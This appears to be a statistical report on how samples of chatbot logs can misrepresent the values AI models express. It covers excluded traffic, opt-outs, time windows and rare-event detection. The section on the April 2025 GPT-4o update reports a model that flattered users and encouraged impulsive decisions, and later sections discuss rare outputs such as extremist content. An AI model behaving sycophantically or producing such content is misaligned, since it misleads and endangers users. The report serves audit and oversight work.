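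| Model | Average length (words) | Reading ease (higher is easier) | Sentiment (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 227 | 26.7 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 305 | 41.8 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 423 | 42.8 | 0.46 |

The paid model's replies were the longest and the least warm. Warmth is also one end of an axis in Anthropic's July 2026 study, so a sample from one plan could well misrepresent another. The difference in length is very robust, but the difference in sentiment is less so, because replies on the same health topic resemble each other and Scherr puts the effective sample at only about 29 independent replies.

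Scherr also reports that the paid model scored highest on six kinds of bias, including gender, age and religion, but the evidence is weak. The scores came from a general-purpose classifier, and the averages for all six were between 0.65 and 0.72 out of 1, which is implausibly high for ordinary health advice. The six scores were also highly correlated within a topic (0.86 to 0.98), so the classifier was probably not distinguishing six kinds of bias. Model and question wording together explained only 2.6 to 4.1 percent of the variation in scores. Scherr cautions against reading the scores as confirmed bias.

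The experiment is a good test of response in context because every model received the same questions. But it is a poor guide to how much real free and paid logs differ, because paying users may ask different things and Scherr reached the models through the API with his own system prompt. The models available on the free and paid plans also change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the free plan in February 2026, three weeks before Scherr collected his data.

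In OpenAI's forecasting study, Williams and colleagues examined only the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series, so their rates do not describe the faster chat models. Anthropic reports that Opus, its more capable line, served 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. A sample of chats therefore underweights Opus in a claim about all of Claude's work. This can bias estimates of Claude's caution, because the July 2026 study found that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 lean in opposite directions on it.

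### Traffic that the developer cannot log

Some traffic is missing because the AI developer could not sample it. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and replies, so later studies can't include them. Customers can also buy access to Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and those conversations may never enter Anthropic's logs. The API figures in the Economic Index cover what Anthropic calls first-party traffic, meaning requests that go directly through Anthropic.

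Models with downloadable weights are the extreme case, because anyone can run them on their own computers, leaving the developer with no record of the conversations. An audit based on the developer's logs would cover only the people who used the developer's own website or API.

Anthropic has published data on the tasks in its first-party API traffic since 2025, and in June 2026 it began to release monthly aggregates. It could in principle apply its 339 value labels to the same traffic, subject to its contracts and privacy commitments. Its published values studies include no such figures, so what is known about business use of Claude covers the work people assign but not the values in the replies.

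### Users who opt out or delete their chats

Survey researchers distinguish poor coverage, where a person is missing from the pollster's list (for example, because they have no telephone), from nonresponse, where a person on the list declines to take part. An opt-out resembles nonresponse if the user belongs to the target population, the developer has the account on record, and the data are missing because of the user's decision. The developer can then count the refusals, and may be able to compare the plan, country and language of users who refused with those of other users. If the researchers never considered a whole business plan, its absence is better described as poor coverage.

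Company defaults strongly affect which users refuse to have their chats used for training. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six now appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic was the last to do so. Until September 2025 it trained on chats only if the user had explicitly agreed, but it now does so unless the user objects. The default for organisations is usually the opposite. OpenAI, for example, does not use their data unless they opt in.

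A pool of consenting users from before the switch would consist mainly of people who made the unusual choice to agree actively, while a later pool would also include many who left the setting alone without thinking about it. Anthropic said the 2026 Claude Code sample for METR came from consumers who "had opted in", but after the switch this phrase may include people who accepted the default.

People who refuse to have their chats used for training can still be included in research. Williams and colleagues restricted their sample to users who allow data use for model improvement, and so did Anthropic for METR's Claude Code sample. Anthropic states no such restriction for the Claude.ai samples it drew for Stanford and Oxford. Its privacy policy, as quoted by King and colleagues, allows the company to use de-identified or aggregated personal data for research.

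Whether the missing users bias an estimate depends on a correlation. Let $a_i$ be the chance that conversation $i$ stays available to researchers, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it expresses the value in question and 0 if it does not. In a large sample,

$$\text{nonresponse bias} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,y)}{\bar a}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average chance of staying available. If people opt out for reasons unrelated to what the model says to them, the covariance is zero and the estimate is unbiased, however many opt out.

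Suppose that 10 percent of conversations concern health or relationships, and that Claude expresses "healthy boundaries" in 20 percent of these and 2 percent of the rest. The true prevalence is 3.8 percent. If users withhold half of the sensitive conversations and a tenth of the others, the remaining 86 percent of conversations give an estimate of 3.0 percent. If users instead withheld the same number at random, the estimate would stay at 3.8 percent.

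The example assumes that people withhold particular conversations, as ChatGPT's users do when they open a Temporary Chat. Survey researchers would call this item nonresponse, because the person takes part but skips a question. An account-wide opt-out is closer to unit nonresponse, where the person refuses the whole interview. If a cautious lawyer opts out, the logs lose her requests for recipes as well as her conversations about clients' secrets. Temporary Chats may well distort a values audit more than account-wide opt-outs that remove the same number of conversations, since users choose them conversation by conversation and probably have the most sensitive topics in mind.

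Deletion also removes chats from the logs, but it leaves less evidence that they existed. California's privacy law gives residents a right to delete their personal information, and researchers may be unable even to count the chats that users deleted before the sample was drawn. More chats are lost as the delay between the conversation and the study grows.

Retention periods also affect which users are missing. King and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps chats for thirty days if the user has opted out of training and for five years otherwise. A researcher who samples January's conversations in June will therefore find mostly users who allowed training, even if the study excludes no one. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to three or 36 months. All six companies also appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality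 checks. The old conversations that remain from users who opted out may therefore be very unrepresentative, because most may have been kept only because something in them looked like a violation.

### Minors, unsupported countries and rarer languages

The rules for minors differ between companies. According to King and colleagues, Anthropic does not allow users under 18 but does not verify ages when people create an account. Google lets younger children use Gemini, and trains on the chats of those aged 13 to 18 only if they agree. Microsoft accepts minors but does not train on chats from logged-in users under 18. Meta and OpenAI allow accounts from age 13.

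OpenAI's usage study left out minors, so it covers only part of ChatGPT's permitted users. In Anthropic's logs, teenagers who ignore the age rule appear as adults. Their conversations are ineligible material in the sampling frame if the claim is about permitted use, but they belong in the sample if it is about what Claude tells the people who talk to it. Nobody can reliably separate these conversations from those of adults. These audits therefore do not show whether a model becomes more protective when talking to a child.

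Whether it matters that the logs leave out people in unsupported countries depends on what the audit is meant to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, for instance. People without access have no conversations, so leaving them out causes no error in a claim about actual use. It does matter for a claim about how the model would treat people anywhere, such as one a government might want before admitting a product to its market. Some people in these countries also reach the models through a VPN (software that hides a user's location) or another company's app, and they then appear in the logs under the wrong country or not at all.

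There is some direct evidence that language coverage matters. Among the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, Anthropic found that Claude leaned furthest toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and furthest toward rigour in English and Russian. One explanation Anthropic considers is that training for consistent values works better in languages with abundant data. If so, we would expect Claude's values to drift most in languages outside the top 20, because many of them have little training data.

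Leaving some languages out of the logs would have little effect on an overall average if they make up little of the traffic. If 2 percent of conversations are in the missing languages and a value is 20 percentage points less common in them, the overall figure is off by only 0.4 points. But an accurate global average is not much use to a speaker of Amharic or Lao, because it doesn't show how common the value is in their language.

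For claims about "AI models" in general, the largest group missing from the logs is people who use another developer's models. King and colleagues cite estimates that the six companies they examined have nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market, and that ChatGPT alone has more than half. Claude's logs therefore cover a small and probably unusual part of chatbot use, and they cannot show what values Gemini or Meta AI expresses.

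### Who is in the public datasets?

Researchers outside the companies can use datasets of conversations that users agreed to release or chose to share. These datasets fill some of the gaps, since they contain several developers' models and anyone can read the text, but they also introduce new kinds of selection.

WildChat offered free access to a model in exchange for consent to publish the conversations, so it attracted people who wanted a free model and did not mind strangers reading what they typed. It probably deterred people who wanted help with a confidential document or a personal crisis. Because the site required no account, it may also have reached people in countries where ChatGPT is unavailable.

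Anthropic's outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's logs, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's skew toward casual and creative use. This skew is compatible with the WildChat site's visitors coming largely from the IT sector, since software developers also write stories and a free, anonymous chatbot is a convenient place to do so.

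LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public dataset, contains a million conversations between 25 models and about 210,000 people. These people used a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. Many were presumably testing the models, and the average conversation has only about two turns.

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid collecting conversations from people who knew that researchers were watching. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots let users create public links to their conversations. The researchers searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for these links and retrieved 142,808 conversations in 101 languages from five chatbots. The conversations average 4.6 turns, more than twice the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

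A conversation entered ShareChat only if the user thought it worth sharing, the link appeared somewhere public, and the Archive recorded it. Yan and colleagues expect this to favour successful, interesting or novel exchanges over routine or failed ones. This selection could bias measurements of the model's values in either direction, because people may hide a conversation in which the model lectured them about a harmful request, or post it because they found the lecture absurd.

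The researchers also suggest that people filter out offensive material before sharing. OpenAI's moderation tool flags 2.9 percent of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05 percent in WildChat and 3.08 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Because ShareChat's rate is so close to LMSYS-Chat-1M's, selective sharing cannot fully explain why it is much lower than WildChat's. WildChat's anonymity is another plausible cause.

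ShareChat is nearly useless for auditing Claude. Only 946 of its conversations, or 0.7 percent, are with Claude, while 72 percent are with ChatGPT. The classifier Detoxify flagged 6.4 percent of Claude's messages and 5.6 percent of its users' messages as toxic, both the highest rates among the five chatbots. In a sample this small, a few communities that like to share provocative chats could produce both rates, so neither shows that Claude is more toxic than the other chatbots in ordinary use.

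Public datasets can still be informative about a company's traffic. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to forecast misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT, though the results were weaker than those from OpenAI's own logs.

### How much could the missing traffic matter?

The size of a coverage error depends on how much of the target population is missing and on how different the missing part is. Let $m$ be the uncovered share of conversations, $P_{\text{cov}}$ the prevalence of a value in the covered part and $P_{\text{unc}}$ its prevalence in the uncovered part. The true prevalence is the weighted average of the two:

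$$P = (1-m)\,P_{\text{cov}} + m\,P_{\text{unc}}$$

An audit of the covered part estimates $P_{\text{cov}}$. Subtracting the true figure gives the bias:

$$\text{coverage bias} = P_{\text{cov}} - P = m\,(P_{\text{cov}} - P_{\text{unc}})$$

Suppose the logs leave out 40 percent of a model's conversations, and strong resistance occurs in 3 percent of the logged conversations and 1 percent of the missing ones. The bias is 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8 percentage points, so the true rate is 2.2 percent and the audit overstates it by more than a third.

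When several groups are missing, each adds its own error to the estimate, and these errors can cancel. Suppose the covered conversations have a rate of 3 percent, business traffic makes up 30 percent of all conversations and has a rate of 1 percent, and users who opt out make up 10 percent and have a rate of 9 percent. Leaving out business traffic makes the estimate 0.6 points too high and leaving out the opt-outs makes it 0.6 points too low, so the covered rate happens to be exactly right. If the auditors then obtained the business traffic but not the opt-outs, their estimate would fall to about 2.3 percent and become less accurate.

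Nobody outside the company knows $P_{\text{unc}}$. Without any assumptions, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Putting these extremes into the formula gives bounds that must contain the true rate if there are no sampling or labelling errors. The interval between them is as wide as the uncovered share, whatever the audit finds. In the 40 percent example, it runs from 1.8 to 41.8 percent.

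These bounds are lopsided for rare behaviours. The audit can't have overstated resistance by more than 1.2 points, since the uncovered rate can't fall below zero, but it could have understated it by far more. An auditor can narrow the interval by assuming that the uncovered rate is within some factor of the covered rate.

| Assumption about the uncovered 40 percent | Possible rate there | Possible overall rate |
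|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 1.8% to 41.8% |
| Within a factor of 10 of the covered rate | 0.3% to 30% | 1.9% to 13.8% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 1% to 9% | 2.2% to 5.4% |
| Within a factor of 2 | 1.5% to 6% | 2.4% to 4.2% |
| Same as the covered rate | 3% | 3% |

Publishing a single figure for "the model" amounts to choosing the last row. Choosing a factor takes judgement, but evidence can inform it. On Claude.ai alone, resistance was about 13 times as common in creative writing as in software development, so a factor of 2 looks too small for business traffic with a very different mix of tasks.

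It is often easier to start with the conclusion and calculate what would make it false. Suppose model A strongly resists users in 3 percent of logged conversations, and the logs miss 40 percent of all conversations. The claim that it resists in fewer than 5 percent of all conversations is then false only if the rate in the missing ones is at least 8 percent. A critic can argue about whether that rate is plausible for, say, customer service bots. The same method works for comparing models. If model B's logged rate is 2 percent and its logs also miss 40 percent of conversations, B resists more often than A overall only if its rate in the missing conversations is more than 1.5 percentage points higher than A's.

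The uncovered share is usually uncertain too, and it depends on whether the audit counts conversations or replies. An agent session with hundreds of steps counts as one conversation, so coding agents might account for a tenth of a model's conversations but most of its replies. If the uncovered share in the example were 60 percent instead of 40, and the uncovered rate could differ from the covered rate by up to a factor of 3, the overall rate could be between 1.8 and 6.6 percent.

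A developer could replace most of this guesswork with a small amount of data. If it labelled a random sample of 1,000 uncovered conversations and found resistance in 1 percent of them, the sample would add an uncertainty of about plus or minus 0.25 percentage points to the overall rate, at 95 percent confidence. Labelling them would cost about 50 cents at the price Tamkin and colleagues reported for their tool. The obstacles are contracts and privacy promises. For traffic that the developer never logged, a business customer would have to do the labelling itself.

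## What does a sample from one week or month miss?

A sample of logs misses conversations outside its dates, just as it misses those of business customers. If the target population is a year of conversations, a one-week sample leaves out about 98 percent of it. By the coverage formula, the bias is then nearly equal to the difference between that week and the rest of the year. The size of that difference depends on how much users' requests and the model change over time.

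### Weekdays, terms and deadlines

In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Weekend conversations shifted from business correspondence and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice, which probably bring out different values. If a model expresses empathy in 10 percent of personal conversations and 2 percent of the rest, empathy appears in 4.8 percent of conversations on a Tuesday and about 6 percent on a Saturday. A seven-day sample represents this cycle well because it includes each day of the week once. A ten-day sample that starts on a Saturday includes four weekend days, so it overstates personal use.

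A sample from one week can miss events that happen once a year. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's July 2026 values study used conversations from two weeks in May, so it missed this peak and Claude's responses during it to anyone tempted to hide income.

School terms also affect what a short sample contains. In the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared a sample from 5 to 12 February with one from the previous November. Coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations, and personal use had risen from 35 to 42 percent. According to a footnote, coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on holiday and by 5 points where term was under way, so holidays explain only part of the fall. New users were also arriving,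 many of them because of Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which ran during the sample period, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 at about the same time. These events make that week a poor basis for generalising about early 2026.

### New models and new prompts

A new model release can quickly make a sample's results out of date. The main sample in *Values in the Wild* ended on 25 February 2025, and 91 percent of its conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two days later, Huang and colleagues began a second sample of 700,000 conversations, all with the newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the paper came out in April, its headline figures mostly described the previous model.

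Some findings changed less than others between the older model and the newer one. The two models shared eight of their ten most common values, and helpfulness was the most common for both, at 24.0 percent for the older model and 22.3 percent for the newer one. Strong resistance fell by nearly a third, from 3.0 to 2.1 percent. But it rose in creative writing, from 9.4 to 10.5 percent, so the overall fall doesn't show that the newer model was more compliant in general. Anthropic's next large values study, with data from May 2026, included neither model.

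OpenAI's models have changed just as fast. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5.1 conversations from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and their GPT-5.2 sample begins on 11 December. A month of traffic can therefore cover nearly all of one model's time as the newest, or parts of two models' time.

For METR's 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic chose a window in April and May that spanned a model release, so that METR could compare usage before and after. Both halves of such a sample fall in the same season and probably include many of the same people, which makes them easier to compare than samples from November and February. METR's early results, as Anthropic summarises them, suggest that newer models save users more time. The window can show how usage changed around that one release, but it is too short to show how people use the new model once they are accustomed to it.

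A model's behaviour can also change under the same name when the developer edits the system prompt. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten its replies. The instruction limited final responses to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Anthropic had found no problem in weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3 percent drop in quality for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

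In a values audit, a limit like this could lower the count of expressed values simply because the model has less room to express them. It could also distort a comparison between models, because the new prompt arrived with Opus 4.7. If that was the release in METR's window (Anthropic doesn't name it), the first four days after the release also had a different prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

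OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-known example of a fault that a short sample could easily miss. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted four calendar days from the end of the rollout to the start of the rollback.

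Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the GPT‑4o update were mostly positive, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Logs from the days after launch were therefore an important source of evidence. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

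How likely is a week's sample to include any of those days? A window of $w$ days overlaps an episode of $d$ days if it starts on any of $w+d-1$ dates. In a period of $T$ days there are $T-w+1$ possible starting dates, so for an episode well inside the period,

$$P(\text{overlap}) = \frac{w+d-1}{T-w+1}$$

A seven-day window chosen at random from a year has about a 3 percent chance of overlapping a four-day episode, since 10 of the 359 possible windows do. A sample spread evenly over the year will include the episode, but only about 1 percent of the sampled traffic will come from those four days.

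Suppose a model is sycophantic in 5 percent of conversations, except during a four-day fault, when the rate rises to 25 percent. The average for the year is 5.2 percent. In almost every seven-day window the rate is 5 percent, so an auditor who samples one week will probably get close to the annual average but miss the fault. If the week happens to include all four days, the rate is 16.4 percent, and the auditor can detect the fault but will greatly overestimate how common sycophancy was over the year.

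A year-long sample of 300,000 conversations would include about 3,300 from the four bad days. That is enough to detect a jump from 5 to 25 percent, but only if the auditor calculates daily rates, because the jump barely changes the annual average. An outside auditor might not think to do this, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, did not announce it in advance, and had already made several major updates to GPT-4o under the same name.

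Faults are harder to recognise when several occur at once. The Claude Code prompt change was one of three problems that Anthropic traced in spring 2026. Another was a bug, fixed on 10 April, that repeatedly deleted Claude's record of its earlier reasoning during a session. Each problem affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback.

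### Slow change in the same users

Other changes are too gradual for a short sample to detect, even if it falls in an ordinary week. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 300 people who had requested their data under European data protection law and donated it for a small payment. The histories contain 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026.

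Over that period, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent. More participants came to treat ChatGPT as a companion, and they disclosed a wider range of personal information. These trends matter for a values audit because the model may express different values when it advises someone who treats it as a friend than when it answers someone who wants a quick fact.

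However, the study by Karnam and colleagues doesn't isolate what happens to a person over time. Its participants had been active for 714 days on average, so many hadn't started using ChatGPT when the period began, and the early figures come from early adopters. OpenAI also replaced the models several times, and the rise in followed suggestions was most noticeable after the release of GPT-4o. The study recruited only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so it excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon gave up.

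WildChat is much less suitable for following individual users over time. Karnam and colleagues found that about 95 percent of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation, and that only 837 met the activity threshold for their study.

One possible shortcut is to compare new and long-standing users in a single week, as Anthropic did with its February 2026 sample. People who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38 percent of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44 percent for the newest users. Those with at least six months' experience also had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher, or 4 after controls for task, model, country and other factors.

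A difference between new and old users in one week is weak evidence about how any of them changed. The old users may be more businesslike because early adopters were more technical from the start, or because people who found Claude useless had left before the sample began, rather than because experience changed them. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. The donated histories give some reason to take them seriously, because there the companion role and sensitive topics grew over time. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they cover different products and measure different things.

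### Recent data or a longer window?

Williams and colleagues had to choose between a long window and recent traffic when they selected old conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour. A long window covers more situations and gives some protection against seasonal swings, while recent traffic is more likely to resemble what the new model will encounter. They chose long windows but later concluded that recent data might have been better.

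For the median category of misbehaviour, weekly rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. For the categories that varied most, those above the 75th percentile, a change of model made more difference than a change of week.

Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated system prompts during the deployments, so the weekly variation does not come only from users. Chance probably contributes too. They had about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations from roughly 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour that occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies would appear less than once a week on average, and its measured rate would vary from week to week even if nothing had changed. Their data run only from August 2025 to March 2026, which is too short to test whether using a full year of traffic would protect a forecast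 against seasonal change.

Preferring recent data makes sense for a forecast of the next few weeks, but less sense for a claim about how a model behaved over a year, because the latest month is only one of the twelve that the claim covers.

### One window, repeated windows and continuous sampling

An auditor who can afford to label 300,000 conversations can take them all from one week or spread them out. Suppose that a value's true prevalence varies between weeks with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. If the auditor picks $k$ of the year's 52 weeks at random, the standard error that comes from the choice of weeks is

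$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{weeks}} = \sigma_w\sqrt{\frac{1-k/52}{k}}$$

The table assumes a $\sigma_w$ of 1 percentage point and constant traffic. It also shows how well each design would detect a four-day fault.

| Design | Error from choice of weeks (points) | Chance of touching the fault | Conversations from the fault, if fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.99 | 3% | 171,000 |
| Four consecutive weeks | 0.48 or more | 9% | 43,000 |
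| One week in each month | About 0.25 | 33% | 14,000 |
| Every day of the year | 0 | 100% | 3,300 |

With 300,000 conversations, the ordinary sampling error is below 0.1 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty in the one-week design comes from the choice of week. Four consecutive weeks give a less precise estimate than four scattered ones if neighbouring weeks are similar, as they are during a school holiday.

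Sampling repeated windows is a reasonable compromise when continuous sampling is impractical, but it can still miss short events. A sample from the first week of every month would have missed the GPT-4o episode at the end of April. Random starting dates avoid such fixed gaps, although for comparisons between years it helps to sample at the same point in the school calendar.

Until 2026, each Economic Index report used a seven-day sample. The June 2026 report switched to sampling some conversations every day, which let Anthropic see the tax peak and the weekend pattern. Anthropic used these data to study tasks and topics, but a company could also label the values in conversations sampled this way. The cost of labelling depends mainly on the number of conversations, so spreading a fixed number over the year should add little to it.

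A longer sample can mix results from different models. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions covers October 2025 to April 2026, a period with several model releases. An average value score over those months might not describe any of the models accurately. An auditor can avoid this by recording the date, model version and system prompt for each conversation and reporting the main results separately for each version.

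### Why each study draws a new sample

Even continuous sampling does not follow individual users unless researchers link each user's conversations, which Anthropic's privacy rules for outside research deliberately make difficult. In the 2026 pilot, each study drew its own random sample from its own time window. Anthropic considers this a protection because anyone combining the studies' published results would be unlikely to find the same person in more than one study.

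Few users appear in two small samples taken months apart. If each study samples one conversation in a thousand and a user has 20 conversations in each window, the user has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in a given study and about a 0.04 percent chance of appearing in both. An intruder could therefore rarely link a user's profession from one study to their illness from another. Researchers also can't tell whether people who received cautious advice in April were asking different questions by October. If personal use rises between two studies, existing users may have changed their habits, or new users may have joined.

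Anthropic says that it would revisit its privacy analysis if it ever supported longitudinal research. It has already linked conversations by user within a single study, a 2026 survey on AI and work that matched about 9,700 respondents to their Claude usage from mid-May to early June, with up to 20 sessions per person. Repeating the survey and matching with the same people would create a panel, which is how survey researchers usually measure individual change. Anthropic could calculate each person's change internally and publish only averages for large groups, but it would have to keep each person's conversations linked for as long as the study ran.

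## How precise is a sample of hundreds of thousands of conversations?

Huang and colleagues found helpfulness in 23.4 percent of 308,210 subjective conversations. If each conversation were an independent random draw, the 95 percent margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.234\times 0.766}{308{,}210}} \approx 0.0015$$

or about 0.15 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of about 2.6 points for the same percentage.

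For rarer values, the margin of error is smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the value's frequency. The relative margin matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether something happens once or three times in 30,000 conversations.

| Value or behaviour | Rate | Expected conversations | Margin (points) | Margin relative to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 72,000 | 0.15 | 0.6% |
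| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 9,200 | 0.06 | 2% |
| A value at 0.04% | 0.04% | 123 | 0.007 | 18% |
| A behaviour at 0.003% | 0.003% | 9 | 0.002 | 64% |

The sample gives very precise estimates for a few dozen common values but rough estimates for most of the others, because three quarters of the values in the study had frequencies below 0.04 percent.

### Conversations from the same user

The simple formula treats each of the 308,210 conversations as an independent piece of evidence. But a novelist who wants blunt criticism today will probably want it again tomorrow, so a second conversation with her adds less information than one with a new user.

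Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which an estimate's variance exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. If every user supplies $m$ conversations to the sample, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar a user's conversations are in whether they express the value. It is 0 if they are no more similar than conversations with different users, and 1 if each user's conversations either all express the value or all lack it.

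The formula comes from adding up one user's conversations. The variance of their sum has $m$ terms equal to $\sigma^2$, one for each conversation, and $m(m-1)$ terms equal to $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the user's average, $\frac{\sigma^2}{m}[1+(m-1)\rho]$, which would be $\sigma^2/m$ if the conversations were independent.

With three conversations per user and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The 308,210 conversations give the same precision as about 193,000 independent ones, and the margin for helpfulness rises from 0.15 to 0.19 points. Both inputs are illustrative, because Huang and colleagues do not report how many users their sample contains. A $\rho$ of 0.3 would be a fairly strong correlation. If Claude expressed helpfulness in one of a user's conversations, it would have a 46 percent chance of doing so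 in another, compared with 16 percent if it had not.

An auditor needs this correction for a claim about Claude's users in general, but not for the rate in one week's logs. A random sample of that week's conversations estimates the week's rate with the simple margin of error, no matter how many come from the same people. Another week would have brought different people, so the number of distinct users limits the precision of a general claim. Sampling a smaller share of conversations shrinks the correction, because $m$ counts only the conversations that enter the sample. If a user has 20 conversations in a week and the auditor draws one in a hundred, then once one is sampled, the other 19 add about 0.2 conversations on average, and the design effect is about 1.06.

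### Heavy users

When users supply different numbers of conversations, $m$ in the formula becomes $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number supplied by user $i$. This is an average that gives more weight to users who supply more conversations. Suppose 95 percent of users supply one conversation each and 5 percent supply 41. The simple average is still three per user, but $m$ rises to about 28. With the same $\rho$, the design effect is 9.2 and the margin for helpfulness is 0.45 points, three times the simple margin.

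WildChat is far more uneven than that. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that 2 percent of the people who requested fiction produced more than 80 percent of the 195,271 fiction conversations. The study estimates about 10,000 users, so that 2 percent is at most about 200 people, who averaged over 750 fiction conversations each. One of them sent more than 30 variations on a time-travel story about the same news editor. With a $\rho$ of 0.3, a study of the values in ChatGPT's fiction would get only about as much precision from all 195,271 conversations as from 1,000 independent ones.

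Heavy users also change the estimate itself. When the researchers kept one conversation per user, fiction's share of WildChat fell from 34 to 7.1 percent. Sampling single turns would give heavy users even more weight if they also hold longer conversations.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) provides good evidence that people's habits persist. The study followed nearly 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Individuals changed little, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within a person. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks, even early on. The study didn't measure which values the model expressed, but Claude often echoes its users' values, so steady habits should produce a positive $\rho$. Hicke and Tomlinson also found large batches of WildChat prompts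 that follow identical templates, for which $\rho$ could be close to 1.

The clustering may be especially strong in emotional conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran classifiers for emotional cues, such as pet names, over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. If a tenth of users encountered a behaviour in half of their conversations and everyone else encountered it in 1 percent, $\rho$ would be about 0.39.

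An auditor who can link conversations to accounts doesn't need to guess $\rho$. They can redraw the sample thousands of times, picking whole users instead of single conversations, and measure how much the estimate varies. Published audits tend to use the simple formula. Williams and colleagues, for example, sampled individual user turns and calculated error bars as if every turn were independent.

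### Behaviour too rare to appear

Auditors often care most about conduct that is much rarer than any common value, such as helping someone to plan an attack. For these behaviours the first problem is seeing a case at all. If a behaviour occurs at rate $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI's models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They note that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

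By the same calculation, if an auditor finds no cases in 100,000 independent conversations, the rate is probably below 0.003 percent, but it need not be zero. In general, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$ when $n$ independent conversations contain no cases. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, a rate of 0.003 percent would mean 3,000 cases a week. Clustering raises the limit to about 0.005 percent if the design effect is 1.6, because the 100,000 conversations then count as only 62,500.

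One sighting may not be enough either, because an auditor looking for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour can overlook a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if at least ten cases appeared in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 sampled items, the lowest rate that met this standard was 0.00286 percent, or 20 expected cases. That rate is nearly seven times the limit given by $3/n$.

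Measuring how often a behavior occurs takes more cases than detecting that it occurs. Williams and colleagues found extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, or about 32 cases in 700,000. The 95 percent interval for that rate, counting only sampling error, is about 3 to 6.5 per 100,000.

The most severe failures may be rarer still. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million has about a 10 percent chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take 30 million conversations. At the price Tamkin and colleagues reported for their tool, labelling that many would cost about $15,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But the labelling model's false alarms would probably far outnumber the three or so real cases.

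An upper limit of 0.003 percent is reassuring for rude remarks but much less so for useful help with a biological weapon, where a single case could matter more than all the others in the sample.

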